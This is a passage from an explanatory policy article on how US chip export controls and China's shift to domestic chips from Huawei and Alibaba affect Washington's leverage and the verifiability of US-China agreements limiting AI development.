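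Narrower agreements avoid much of this problem. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei imagines four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Neither country gains from a terrorist's pandemic, so they could agree to the ban without settling which of them leads in AI. Chip denial probably damages agreements of that kind least and agreements to slow the race most.

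### Losing the leverage of a supplier

Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal. Such a threat works only while China needs what it would lose. By Bernstein's estimates, a threat to halt Nvidia's sales would have affected two thirds of China's new chip supply in 2024 but only about a twelfth in 2026. Chips that China has already installed would keep working in either case.

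Renting compute to Chinese laboratories gave Washington another source of leverage, because Washington can put pressure on data centres in Malaysia or Singapore that depend on American hardware. If the November rule drives Chinese customers away, Washington will lose that leverage. The Straits Times reported that executives from Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese laboratories will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. Chen said the restrictions had made everyone more determined to switch.

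Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia predicts in the same report that the change will become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software work well together. Part of the reason is that each kind of chip requires engineers to rewrite and tune the programs that run a model, as DeepSeek did to run V4 on Huawei's chips. After years of that work, a company has much less to gain from a renewed offer of Nvidia chips, because accepting would mean maintaining two systems and depending again on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

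The shift to domestic chips would also make a limit harder to verify. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by the SALT treaties of the 1970s, but no one can see from outside whether a data centre is training a more powerful model or answering users' questions. Chips are among the few things an outsider can count. When most of China's chips came from Nvidia, sales records gave a rough upper bound on its compute, excluding smuggled chips. American suppliers could also have built in features that report a chip's location or use. Washington has no such records for the chips that Huawei and Alibaba make for domestic use, and cannot require those features in them.

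Some of this loss of leverage would have happened without US controls. Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own chip industry, as NDTV notes, and it wanted self-sufficiency before the controls began. Keeping China dependent would also have required Washington to keep selling it chips that made Chinese models stronger. This leverage is worth preserving only if a government intends to use it, and no American administration since 2022 has offered China chips in return for a limit on AI development.

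The United States and its allies still control much of the equipment that Huawei's suppliers need to make advanced chips, so they can influence how quickly China's capacity grows. This influence acts slowly, because cutting off a machine or a spare part reduces the number of chips a factory can make the next year but doesn't stop data centres from training models on the Ascend chips they already have.

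The loss matters most for a limit that Washington would impose or enforce from outside. A limit that both governments wanted could work with Chinese chips. It might be easier to verify in one respect, because a few domestic manufacturers could give inspectors a complete count of the chips. But inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and data centres, and Beijing could end that access at any time.
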